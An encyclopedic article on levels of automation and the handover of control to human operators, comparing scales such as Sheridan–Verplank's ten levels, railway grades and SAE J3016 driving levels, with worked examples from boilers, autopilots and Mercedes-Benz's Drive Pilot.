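# Levels of automation and the handover to a human operator

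## What it means for a machine to act alone

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people would otherwise do. Levels of automation describe how far a machine has taken over a task, from a tool that a person works by hand to a system that runs with nobody present. Handover is the passing of control from the machine to a person, usually because something has happened that the machine cannot deal with. For example, an aircraft's autopilot may disconnect so that the pilots have to fly by hand, or a car may signal its driver to take the wheel. Some vehicles now have no driver to take over. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

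In 1991, Charles Billings gave a widely accepted definition of automation as "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention". Earlier definitions each fitted only one kind of system, according to *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on pilots and automatic equipment. Billings's definition does not specify how long the machine must run without intervention. For cars, SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation are the best known, counts a system as driving automation only if it performs part or all of the driving on a sustained basis (*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2026). It excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts without input from the driver, because the braking is momentary and does not change the driver's role.

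### The control loop

Most automatic machines work by repeating a cycle called a control loop. A sensor measures some condition, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a response, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or burner carries out the response. This changes the condition, which the sensor then measures again. A room thermostat set to 20 °C might fire the boiler when the room falls to 19.5 °C and shut it off at 20.5 °C. The one-degree gap keeps the burner from switching on and off every few seconds.

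A loop responds only to what its sensor measures. If someone leaves a window open in January, the room never reaches 20.5 °C, so the boiler burns all day. No part has broken and the thermostat is working as its designers intended, but it wastes fuel. An exceptional condition, or exception, is a situation that the machine's design does not cover, or in which its normal behaviour would be wrong. Broken parts cause many exceptions, but ordinary events that the designers did not consider can also cause them.

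A householder who feels a draught, closes the window and turns down the thermostat is running a second, slower control loop around the thermostat's own. In the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy call this supervisory control, in which a person starts, monitors and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically.

### Doing, monitoring and fallback

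A machine can take over one of three jobs and leave the others to a person. The first is doing the task, which means running its control loop. The second is monitoring, which means watching the process and its surroundings for signs of trouble. The third is the fallback, which covers what happens when the system fails or reaches its limits, and which person or device is responsible for making it happen.

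The earlier edition of SAE International's driving automation standard, *J3016* (2021), has an example of each case, though a passenger in the back seat might notice no difference among the three until something went wrong. The first feature steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead on a motorway, while the driver monitors it and provides the fallback. The second does all of the driving in a motorway traffic jam, including watching the road, but a human must drive once the traffic clears. The third drives within a mapped city centre and provides its own fallback.

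These divisions describe what designers expect of each party, but people do not always meet those expectations. SAE International states that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A system's level therefore specifies who should be monitoring, but is not evidence that anyone is doing so.

Machines can also do the monitoring. In 1987 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener proposed that the amount of controlling a computer does can vary separately from the amount of monitoring it does. A pilot may fly by hand while a warning system tracks the height of the ground below, or the autopilot may fly while the pilot watches the instruments. According to Gawron, Wiener expected a crew that does everything manually to face heavy workload and fatigue, and a crew whose controlling and monitoring are both automated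 to face boredom, complacency and a gradual loss of skills.

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) define these terms in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risks from AI systems. A human in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions throughout its operation. A human on the loop supervises the system but does not usually have to intervene to keep it working. A human out of the loop rarely or never monitors the system or intervenes in it. Researchers who study pilots and drivers also use "out of the loop" to describe the state of mind of a person who has lost track of what the process is doing and so cannot readily take over. Someone assigned to be on the loop can fall into this state while still at their post.

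### Scope and exceptions

Most arrangements between people and automatic machines can be classified by who sets the machine's scope and who or what detects that conditions have become exceptional. The scope is the set of tasks and conditions in which the machine is authorised to act alone. It may be set by the designer, a regulator, the customer or, to some extent, the machine itself. Exceptional conditions may be detected by a person on watch, a separate safety device or the machine's own checks, but sometimes nobody notices them until the damage appears.

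How much a machine controls and whether it checks for exceptions are separate questions. ARC Advisory Group, an industrial consultancy, gives the example of a bottling plant. A simple labelling line pastes a label on every bottle. A better one recognises bottles that are not full and pushes them off the line. Both have the same very narrow scope, but only the second checks for exceptions. It is also easy to build a system with a broad scope and no such checks. A control system might run the heating, ventilation and blinds of a whole office block through every season without testing whether its temperature sensors work. If one of them stuck at 15 °C, the system would keep heating that floor until someone reported the problem.

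Giving a machine wider scope therefore doesn't make it better at recognizing its limits; someone has to design that ability separately. Its absence matters more when mistakes are more serious. A labelled but half-empty bottle is a nuisance, and a factory may reasonably tolerate a few.

Definitions of "autonomous" differ on whether a machine must be able to change its own goal or domain of use. In *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the National Academies use a definition under which a fully autonomous craft carries out its mission without human intervention "within a defined scope", adapting to conditions. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote, reserves the term for a system that can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside control. A driverless taxi confined to one city meets the first definition but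 not the second. SAE International advises against using the term.

### One boiler, four arrangements

A boiler that heats a house is a useful test case because engineers have automated boilers in stages and written down who must be present at each one. The most detailed British account is the Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), which covers industrial plant. The companion *Guidance on Safe Operation of Hot Water Boilers* (2020) also excludes domestic boilers, but recommends applying its general principles to them where they fit.

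In the simplest arrangement, a person runs the boiler by hand. The householder lights the burner, watches the gauge and turns off the gas when the water is hot enough. The same person sets the scope, notices any fault and acts on it. Industry still works this way when a boiler's controls are very basic. The Combustion Engineering Association then requires a competent operator to stay close enough to see and hear the alarms for as long as the boiler runs. It also wants operators trained to recognise when they have reached the limits of their expertise and should call for help.

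In a boiler with a thermostat and a safety cut-out, the thermostat runs the control loop. The cut-out is a separate device that stops the burner if the water passes a temperature that the designers chose. British industrial guidance on hot water boilers divides them into two classes, with different rules, according to whether the cut-out temperature exceeds 110 °C. The householder picks the room temperature, but the designers have set the scope. They also did the hard part of recognising the exception years in advance, by working out that overheating would be dangerous and how to measure it. The cut-out detects that fault and acts on it, but it cannot detect a flue that leaks carbon monoxide, because the leak doesn't change the water temperature.

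Older steam boilers illustrate two policies for what happens after a cut-out has acted, as the Combustion Engineering Association explains. When the water drops to a first low mark, the burner stops, and it restarts automatically once the level recovers. If the water keeps falling to a second mark, the burner locks out, and nobody may restart it until they have found the cause and restored the water. A brief dip that corrects itself is probably routine, but a level that keeps falling has a cause that the controls cannot identify. The lock-out is the simplest form of handover, because the machine reaches a safe state before a person takes charge.

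The third arrangement replaces the thermostat with a controller that checks the boiler's flame, pressure and water, shuts the boiler down when a reading goes out of range, and sends a message to an engineer, who finds the cause and restarts it. The manufacturer sets the scope of what the controller does. Industrial sites often divide the human part further. At one grade of supervision, the person on site may only need to press a red button when a red light comes on and contact the duty boiler operator. Someone whose only function is to monitor alarms must not reset the boiler after a lock-out. Judging whether the boiler is fit to run again takes much more training than responding to an alarm.

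The less often an operator is present, the more the equipment must do. The association's grades run from an operator beside the boiler, to one who can reach it within five minutes, to one who visits daily, to one who visits every 72 hours. With remote monitoring and daily visits, an alarm must sound if the monitoring system fails or loses its connection. With visits every 72 hours, the boiler must also shut itself down, because otherwise a lost connection could be mistaken for a day without problems. The association describes this last grade as extremely rare, partly because of the cost of the equipment and partly because risk assessments reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen. More automation does not always mean fewer people. A boiler that can safely run on daily visits still needs an operator present at start-up, and a factory that cannot do without steam may keep a highly automated boiler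 fully staffed.

In the fourth arrangement the householder tells a system to keep the house comfortable as cheaply as possible. The system chooses the temperatures and the hours, perhaps from the weather forecast, the price of fuel and the family's habits. The householder has set a goal but only a loose scope, and the only firm limits are those the installer built in. The cut-out can still deal with mechanical faults as before. The difficulty comes when every reading is normal but the plan is wrong. Suppose the family goes away for a fortnight in a hard frost. Nobody is at home to feel cold, so the cheapest plan is to leave the heating off, and the pipes freeze. To prevent this, the system would have to detect that the goal no longer matched what the householder wanted, then either ask the householder or keep the house at a safe minimum temperature. If it did neither, nobody would act until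 the family came home. An installer can prevent this particular failure by fixing a minimum temperature, but that again relies on the designers to foresee the problem.

### Unattended and intelligent processes

The second and fourth arrangements point towards the two ends of the range. An unattended process runs with nobody watching, within a scope its designers fixed in advance. An intelligent process receives a goal, works out how to reach it, and must recognise exceptional conditions itself. Both names are plain descriptions, and the established scales of automation label their ends differently. "Unattended" is still an ordinary engineering term. Standards Australia's *AS 2593* (2021) has a chapter on management systems for unattended boilers, and sellers of office-software robots also use the word.

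A process does not have to be intelligent to run unattended. In *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, noted a significant increase in boilers running without staff and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls. Operators could leave because the designers had listed the dangerous conditions, fitted a dependable detector for each, and chosen a response, shutting down, that is nearly always safe. A fixed scope and a few limiters work well when the dangers can be listed and reliably detected and there is a safe response. These requirements are harder to meet for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-flight, and for a car in a city, where no designer can list everything that might appear in the road.

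Situations that the designers never thought of are the reason for building an intelligent process, but they also make its failures harder to catch. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether a cut-out trips at its set temperature. No comparable test covers a system's ability to recognise unforeseen situations. Assigning that job to the machine, like assigning a role to the inattentive driver, describes only what should happen.

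## The main scales of automation and what they measure

Engineers and regulators usually define what they expect of people and machines on a numbered scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The scales measure different things, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Some measure how much of a decision a computer makes, while others measure how much work remains for a driver or for the staff on a train.

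### Ten levels for a single decision

One of the oldest scales still in wide use came from work on underwater robots. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often an arm, that a person controls from a distance. In the 1970s engineers hoped that teleoperators would take over from divers at dangerous depths. Some undersea jobs were the same every time, so a fixed program could do them, but many were different each time and still needed a person's judgement. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways of dividing a decision between the operator and the computer. Their table ran to three pages, and later writers usually condense it to something like this:

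1. The person decides and acts with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
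9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without involving the person at all.

Suppose a robot arm has to lift an object from the seabed and the computer has found four places to grip it. At Level 3 the operator might see the best two. At Level 5 the computer selects one and waits for the operator to press a button. At Level 6 it selects one, counts down from ten seconds and closes the gripper unless the operator stops it. Levels 5 and 6 could use the same software and almost the same screen, but if the operator is asleep or busy, the arm grips the object only at Level 6.

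The ten levels measure different things. From Level 2 to Level 4 the computer's advice narrows, Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale leaves out the conditions in which the computer may act and who should notice when those conditions change. For example, a robotic arm that closes on anything within reach and one that first checks for a diver's hand could both be at Level 7.

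### A level for each function

A single number also cannot show that a machine may do one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high.

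The collision-avoidance system on an airliner, for example, automates the first three functions almost completely. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, calculates whether any of them is dangerously close, and displays an instruction to climb or descend. On many aircraft, however, it is not connected to the flight controls, so a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. On the ten-level scale it would be at Level 4, the same as a route planner that recommends a road, although pilots have only seconds to respond and are trained to obey the instruction.

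Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as a design method. A designer proposes a level of automation for each function, then considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. In a second stage, the designer considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The method works only if designers can predict the effects on the operator from the level, and researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

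*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, uses a similar division. Its four functions are monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and the person, the computer or both may perform each function. Unlike the 1978 list, this scale counts monitoring as a task.

### Grades for trains

Railway engineers grade automation by what the staff on a train still have to do. At Grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight, as on a street tram. At Grade 1 a driver still controls the train, but equipment enforces speed limits and stops the train if it passes a red signal. At Grade 2 the train starts, runs and stops automatically between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and takes over if something fails. A Grade 3 train has no driver in the cab, but an attendant on board deals with emergencies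 and often operates the doors. At Grade 4, called unattended train operation, the train needs no staff on board.

Moving from Grade 2 to Grade 3 removes the person who watches the track. The railway has to make up for this with fences, tunnels, platform doors or obstacle detectors, so the grade depends on the line as well as on the train. At Grade 4 the railway also has to replace the attendant. If a passenger's coat catches in a door or smoke fills a carriage, equipment has to detect the problem or a passenger has to call the control room. A Grade 4 metro is an unattended process in the sense used here, because its designers decided in advance where it would run and what could get in its way.

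### Six levels for driving

SAE International's J3016 defines driving levels from 0 to 5. Four tests are enough to place a system on this scale. The first three cover doing, monitoring and fallback, and the fourth covers scope.

The first test is who steers and controls the speed. If the driver does both, the car is at Level 0, even if it has automatic emergency braking. If the system continuously does one of them, such as keeping a set distance from the car ahead, the car is at Level 1. If the system does both at once, the car is at Level 2 or higher.

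The next task is watching the road. A Level 2 system detects some objects and events but cannot recognise or respond to others, so the driver has to watch throughout. A system that does all of the detecting and responding is at Level 3 or higher.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. A Level 3 system issues a takeover request when it fails or is about to leave its scope, and a person who was free to stop watching must then respond. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal-risk condition without help, for instance by parking on the hard shoulder. Some Level 3 systems can also do this when the shoulder is clear, but SAE International keeps them at Level 3 unless they can do it whenever necessary. SAE also assigns Level 3 to systems that occasionally rely on a remote person to perform the fallback.

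The last test is whether the system is limited to certain conditions. Levels 1 to 4 apply within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A Level 5 system has no such limits and must cope wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in its region of the world. A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait during a flood or a white-out snowstorm.

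A car that drives itself only on motorways shows how the fallback test works. As it nears its exit, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. The chime and dashboard message could be identical at Levels 3 and 4, but a Level 4 car parks itself safely if the person is asleep, while at Level 3 safety depends on the person waking up.

The levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so "a Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with a Level 3 feature switched on. The standard also leaves out the decisions about whether and where to travel, which the user makes even at Level 5.

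SAE International first issued J3016 in 2014. The current version dates from April 2021, and SAE International's catalogue page listed no later one in 2026. The 2021 changes included a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). In August 2023, SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes an equivalent document, began a project to replace the 2021 text. Their joint edition was still current but under review in September 2026.

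### Five systems on the scales

The table below places five systems on these scales and adds the two questions about scope and exceptions. Only some of the placements follow directly from the definitions, and the others, such as a train grade for a car, are approximate. The ten-level column applies to the ordinary control of movement. Other decisions, such as choosing a route, could have a different level.

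| System | Ten-level scale | Four functions | Train grade | Driving level | Who sets the scope? | Who recognises exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilot with its crew | 7 | High for acting, low for deciding | About 2 | Poor fit; 2 is closest | Manufacturer and regulator; the crew choose modes and targets | The crew, helped by warning systems |
| Unattended metro | 7 or above | High for all four | 4 | 4 | The railway and its designers | Protection equipment and control-room staff |
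| Level 2 car | 7 | High for acting, partial for the rest | About 2 | 2 | Manufacturer; the driver judges when to use it | The driver |
| Level 3 car | 7 or above | High for all four until a takeover request | Between 2 and 3 | 3 | Manufacturer; the system enforces the limits | The system, though the user must respond to obvious mechanical faults |
| Robotaxi | 7 or above | High for all four | About 4 | 4 | Developer and regulator; the system enforces the limits | The system, sometimes with remote assistance |

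The ten-level scale barely separates the five machines, because each one steers or brakes first and at most informs someone afterwards, which puts them all at Level 7 or above. The scale works better for separate decisions that a person has time to consider than for movements that a machine adjusts many times a second.

The metro and the robotaxi are both at Level 4, although the robotaxi is much harder to build. SAE International makes the same point about airport shuttles and other people movers on enclosed tracks, which have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is a greater technical challenge than a Level 4 shuttle behind barriers. Part of the reason, shown in the last column of the table, is that a metro's designers can keep most exceptions off the track, whereas a robotaxi has to recognise them as they appear.

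### Why an airliner autopilot fits the driving levels badly

An airliner's autopilot holds its heading and height, an autothrottle holds its speed, and two pilots supervise. Their supervision differs from that of a Level 2 driver, who also oversees automated steering and speed control but has to watch the road because a pedestrian may step into it at any moment. The pilots mainly monitor instruments. At cruising height they are often in cloud or darkness and can see little through the window, and air traffic controllers and a collision-avoidance system also help keep aircraft apart. At that height, pilots usually have longer than a driver to work out what has gone wrong, though they have much less time near the ground.

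J3016's concept of fallback also fits aircraft poorly, because it defines a minimal-risk condition as a stable, stopped state, which an aircraft cannot reach until it has landed. If an autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, the crew must keep flying the aircraft. A Level 4 equivalent would have to choose an airport and land there without help, as emergency systems on some small aircraft can.

Pilots also combine automatic functions in ways that have no natural order. A pilot may fly by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, or use the autopilot and set the thrust by hand, and neither is clearly the higher level. Several airlines learned this from experience, according to a 2013 report by a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, quoted in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines began with rigid policies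 that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, but later dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose whatever combination of functions suited the situation.

### What a level leaves out

The manufacturer assigns a driving automation level based on what it intends the system and the user to do. SAE International states that nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. The level stays the same if the user neglects their part, and a prototype intended for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and intervenes to prevent crashes. These rules make sense for classifying systems, because otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver looked at a phone. But a level describes the intended design and is not a safety rating, though a buyer could easily mistake it for one.

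Carmakers and the press have brought the levels to a much wider public than the engineers who wrote them intended. For *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with seven experts from industry, government and research, and examined news stories, advertising and owners' manuals. They found that buyers come across the levels in the media and in showrooms, but that the manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, BMW and other makers use brand names instead. Some manufacturers advertise "Level 2+", although J3016 forbids fractional levels and does not rank one level above another. The workshop was small and entirely European, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but the manuals and advertisements show directly how companies use the terms.

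Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. The survey shows widespread confusion, but it doesn't show that the levels caused it. Product names may have contributed just as much. In another study that Kim and colleagues cite, four out of ten commercial vehicles had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function.

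Specialists get confused too. Kim and colleagues classify lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but J3016 excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment when a car drifts. The function they describe, which keeps a car centred in its lane, would count as Level 1 if it worked continuously. Two products can therefore have nearly the same name even though one is Level 1 and the other is outside the levels.

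The motoring columnist Alex Roy wants to abolish the levels. Roy (2018) argued in *How the Language of Self-Driving Is Killing Us* that they were beyond repair. In a follow-up column for The Drive, *The Language of Self-Driving Cars Is Dangerous*, he called them "conceptually vague yet technologically restrictive" and blamed them for deaths. He dismissed the defence that engineers wrote the levels for other engineers, since journalists, investors and marketers also use them. He is right that a standard's effects depend on who uses it, but he would need crash evidence that separates the levels' influence from that of advertising, brand names and ordinary inattention to show that they have caused deaths.

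Kim and colleagues describe Roy's replacement, which has two categories. "Geotonomous" vehicles drive themselves fully within a certain area, and human-assisted vehicles need supervision. The scheme is easy to understand, but it has no obvious place for a Level 3 car, which doesn't need supervision but does need a person ready to drive.

### Several dimensions in one number

Another objection is that a single scale combines things that vary independently. SAE International concedes this in J3016, which describes the system's role and its operating conditions as separate axes, merged for simplicity. An accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 feature therefore has to give both its level and its operational design domain, as in "Level 4 in central Phoenix, below 45 miles an hour, in dry weather". Headlines and advertisements usually give only the level.

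The scale also doesn't account well for people and machines that work on the same task together. In haptic shared control, for example, the driver and the system both apply force to the steering wheel, and each can sense the other's input. Kim and colleagues report that critics see this as a gap in J3016, which mostly assigns each task to either the driver or the system. Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by adapting a ten-level scale from Sheridan's later work to cars, but others have found that scale confusing to apply also.

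Kim and colleagues propose replacing the single scale with at least two, one for what the system can do and where, and one for what the person is responsible for. They suggest a detailed version for experts and a few plainly named modes for the public, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute already uses three modes for the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. In its automated mode, the driver has to resume driving when the system requests it, so it corresponds roughly to Level 3.

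Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* classifies trips, vehicles and features separately. Its trip types describe what a traveller has to do. On one type, you must drive if prompted in order to stay safe, and on another, you must do so in order to reach your destination. This is the difference between Levels 3 and 4 in the motorway example, in words a driver could use without knowing the standard.

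Another proposal measures automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can have high levels of both. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers continuously move the wing and tail surfaces while the pilot directs the flight with a stick. A single scale from manual to automatic represents this arrangement poorly, because it is based on the assumption that more control by the computer means less control by the pilot. Earl Wiener also avoids this assumption by separating controlling from monitoring.

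These alternatives describe systems more accurately, but they are harder to remember and to write into law. Kim and colleagues, who want reform, accept that a clearly better system is hard to devise.

### Whether levels predict performance

The most serious scientific criticism concerns the use of levels to predict how well people will work with a machine. Jamieson and Skraaning study operators in settings such as nuclear control rooms. In a reply to Kaber, they argue that after 65 years of research the levels still do not give designers reliable predictions for complex workplaces.

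Jamieson and Skraaning draw part of their evidence from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found regular links between the degree of automation and how people performed. Only four of the 18 included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four along with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the five studies, worse in another and not clearly different in the other three.

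Five studies are too few to prove that no pattern exists. The method also ranked results as different only if the difference was statistically significant, so a real but modest effect in a small experiment would count as no effect. The comparison does show that little of the evidence came from people doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may be useful for predicting performance on simple tasks, but they object to applying those predictions to a control room or a cockpit.

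At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said that a technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. He asked whether anyone present found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, research on levels gave them no useful guidance on whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with a single one that coordinated the rest, or on which member of the crew should do so.

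According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber agrees that the results of individual experiments conflict and that research should move closer to real workplaces. But he defends levels as handy for designers and as the best tool the field has, and he would not discard them before a replacement exists. He proposes defining finer levels and collecting better data. He also cites SAE International's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels are useful.

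Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a lack of alternatives is no reason to keep a theory that fails, and that finer categories will not help if the underlying concept is wrong. They have the better argument on prediction, because designers will test a system with real operators if they know that no reliable forecast exists, but may not if they trust a poor one. J3016, however, is meant to state who is supposed to do what, not to forecast performance, and it can do that even if Kaber's finer levels never predict anything. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), SAE International's report for the standard's tenth anniversary, defends it on similar grounds, describing it as a shared vocabulary that developed along with the technology and came to include the human roles.

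People who run complex machines continue to create new scales. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) adapts the driving levels to particle accelerators, which produce beams of fast-moving particles. At Level 1, software helps operators adjust the beam. At Level 3, the accelerator keeps itself stable until the goals or conditions change, and at Level 5 it needs no operator for routine work. A survey in September 2025 received 29 complete responses. About a third of the accelerators were at Level 1, only the Large Hadron Collider was at Level 4, and none was at Level 5.

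Two people independently rated each of two accelerators for the present, after planned upgrades, and in about ten years. Their ratings differed by one level in four of the six comparisons. The sample is tiny, and four of the six comparisons concerned the future, but even people who know the same machine may disagree about its level. The accelerator levels also don't match those for cars. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within its scope, whereas human oversight "remains essential" at Level 4 on the accelerator scale.

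## How the scope of a machine's authority is set

A level of driving automation does not specify where, when and in what weather a machine may act alone, so engineers have to set those limits separately. They have four main ways to do this. They can alter the machine's surroundings so that little can go wrong, give a trained operator a set of narrow modes to choose from, state a goal with constraints, or list the conditions in which the machine may run. Most machines combine these methods, and each method leaves some situations uncovered.

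### Altering the surroundings

An unattended metro's fences, tunnels and platform doors keep nearly everything off the track, so the train's computer doesn't have to tell a child from a suitcase on the rails. At stations with platform doors, the train stops with its own doors opposite them, and an interlock keeps it from leaving until sensors show both sets have closed.

The scope here is a physical place, and staff can check its limits by walking along the fence. The barrier does not protect against hazards that enter through the permitted openings or start inside it. For example, a passenger may stand in the gap between the train and the platform doors if it is wide enough. Hazards that start inside the barrier include a cracked rail or a tool that the night maintenance crew left behind.

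The method is expensive to extend because every extra kilometre of line needs the same protection, and no city could fence off all its streets. Carmakers still use a form of it when they restrict a system to motorways, where road builders have already removed crossings, oncoming traffic and nearly all pedestrians.

### Modes that a trained person selects

Pilots set the scope of an airliner's autopilot by selecting modes, and they change it many times in one flight. In altitude hold, the autopilot keeps the aircraft at one height. In heading mode, it turns the aircraft to the compass heading a pilot has dialled in and holds it. In approach mode, it follows two radio beams from the runway, one for alignment and one for the angle of descent. Each mode gives the autopilot a few quantities to control and a target for each, until a pilot selects another mode or the autopilot disconnects.

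With this arrangement the manufacturer doesn't have to describe in advance every situation that suits heading mode. The crew decide when to use it as they fly, based on their charts, the weather and the controllers' instructions. But the autopilot does not check their choice. It will hold a heading towards a mountain, and in approach mode it will line the aircraft up with a runway that has a lorry on it.

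The crew must also know which mode is on. Suppose that one dial sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, and a pilot enters "33" for a slope of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the aircraft would descend that slope at about 800 feet a minute. If the dial is instead setting the rate, the autopilot will still work as designed, but the aircraft will descend at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast.

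### A goal with constraints

A planning system receives a goal instead of a target heading or temperature. It looks for the plan *p* that minimizes a function *C(p)*, subject to the constraints *g₁(p) ≤ b₁, g₂(p) ≤ b₂* and so on. For a car, *C* might be the price of the trip, *g₁* its duration and *b₁* the longest duration the owner will accept.

General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, described a future "Mission Mode" in which a car would collect groceries or drop off laundry with nobody inside, but he gave no launch date (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). An owner might ask for the shopping to be home by six, as cheaply as possible and within the law. The cheapest plan that meets these conditions might have the car wait an hour in the sun for a discounted charging slot while the frozen food thaws in the boot.

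That plan breaks no constraint. If something appears in neither the cost nor the constraints, the planner gives it no weight and will sacrifice any amount of it to save a few pence. The heating system that let the pipes freeze failed in the same way. The owner can add a constraint about frozen food, and another after the next mishap, but the specification will still cover only the things somebody has thought of.

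### Listing the permitted conditions

An operational design domain is such a list from the start. The table below gives a small example for an imaginary car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, and shows how the car could check each condition.

| Condition | Permitted range | What the car can measure | What the car must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with separated carriageways, no roadworks | Its own position | That it is on the motorway and not a parallel road; that cones and signs ahead mean roadworks |
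| Speed | 0 to 60 km/h | Wheel speed | Nothing of importance |
| Weather | Above 4 °C, no heavy rain or fog | Air temperature, water thrown up by the wheels | Ice on the road; how far it can see through fog |
| Light | Daylight | Brightness at the cameras, time of day | That a dark image means dusk and not a short tunnel or a dirty lens |
| Map coverage | Roads on the stored map | Whether its position is on the map | That the road still matches the map |

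All five conditions must hold at once, and the car's authority ends when any one of them fails. Speed is easy to check. Temperature is harder because the designers care about ice, and air temperature is only a stand-in for it. A bridge can be icy when the air is at 5 °C, while a dry road at 3 °C may be safe. The threshold therefore allows some dangerous conditions and excludes some harmless ones, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

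Fog is harder to detect because it degrades the cameras the car uses to detect it. A faint image could mean fog, or that there is nothing ahead to see. Map coverage is also hard to confirm. The car can instantly look up its position on the map, but a road crew may have moved the lanes that morning, and the only sign would be a mismatch between the map and the sensors.

A list of conditions also leaves out events that can happen while every condition is met. On a sunny, mapped motorway at 40 km/h, a mattress may fall off a van or a police officer may wave the traffic onto the hard shoulder. Restricting the system to the listed conditions makes such events less frequent but does not rule them out.

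Each added condition also reduces the time in which the car may drive, and a few together can leave very little. Suppose that 60% of a commuter's motorway driving is in daylight, 85% is free of heavy rain and fog, 90% is above 4 °C and 15% is below 60 km/h. If these conditions were independent, all four would hold for 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.15 of the time, which is about 7%, or four minutes in every hour. In practice they are linked, since jams are more common by day, so the true share could be much higher.

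### Drive Pilot's conditions

The best-documented example on public roads is Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz offered on its S-Class and its electric EQS saloon. *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system* (Hübner, 2021) reports that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted it type approval on 2 December 2021. The approval was based on UN Regulation 157, which sets international safety requirements for cars that keep themselves in a lane. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* (2021) gives the original speed limit as 60 km/h and the length of suitable motorway as over 13,100 kilometres.

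The usual reason for restricting a carmaker's most advanced system to traffic jams, which the safety engineer Koopman (2021) summarised without endorsing in *Mercedes and Autonomous Driving*, is that at low speed in congestion, strange things are less likely to happen too suddenly for the car to react. Lower speed also shortens the stopping distance. A car that brakes steadily at *a* metres per second squared from a speed of *v* metres per second needs *v²/2a* metres to stop. With *a* at 6, that is 23 metres from 60 km/h, 58 metres from 95 km/h and 109 metres from 130 km/h, plus the distance travelled while the system reacts. The sensors have to recognise a stationary object at least that far away.

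In December 2024 the German authority raised the limit to 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) describes the change as a free software update that needed no new parts and could be used "under certain conditions" on all 13,191 kilometres of the Autobahn network. The safety assessment may have taken more work than the software. TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) lists test drives on tracks and public roads, hazard and computer security analyses, and a report of almost 150 pages.

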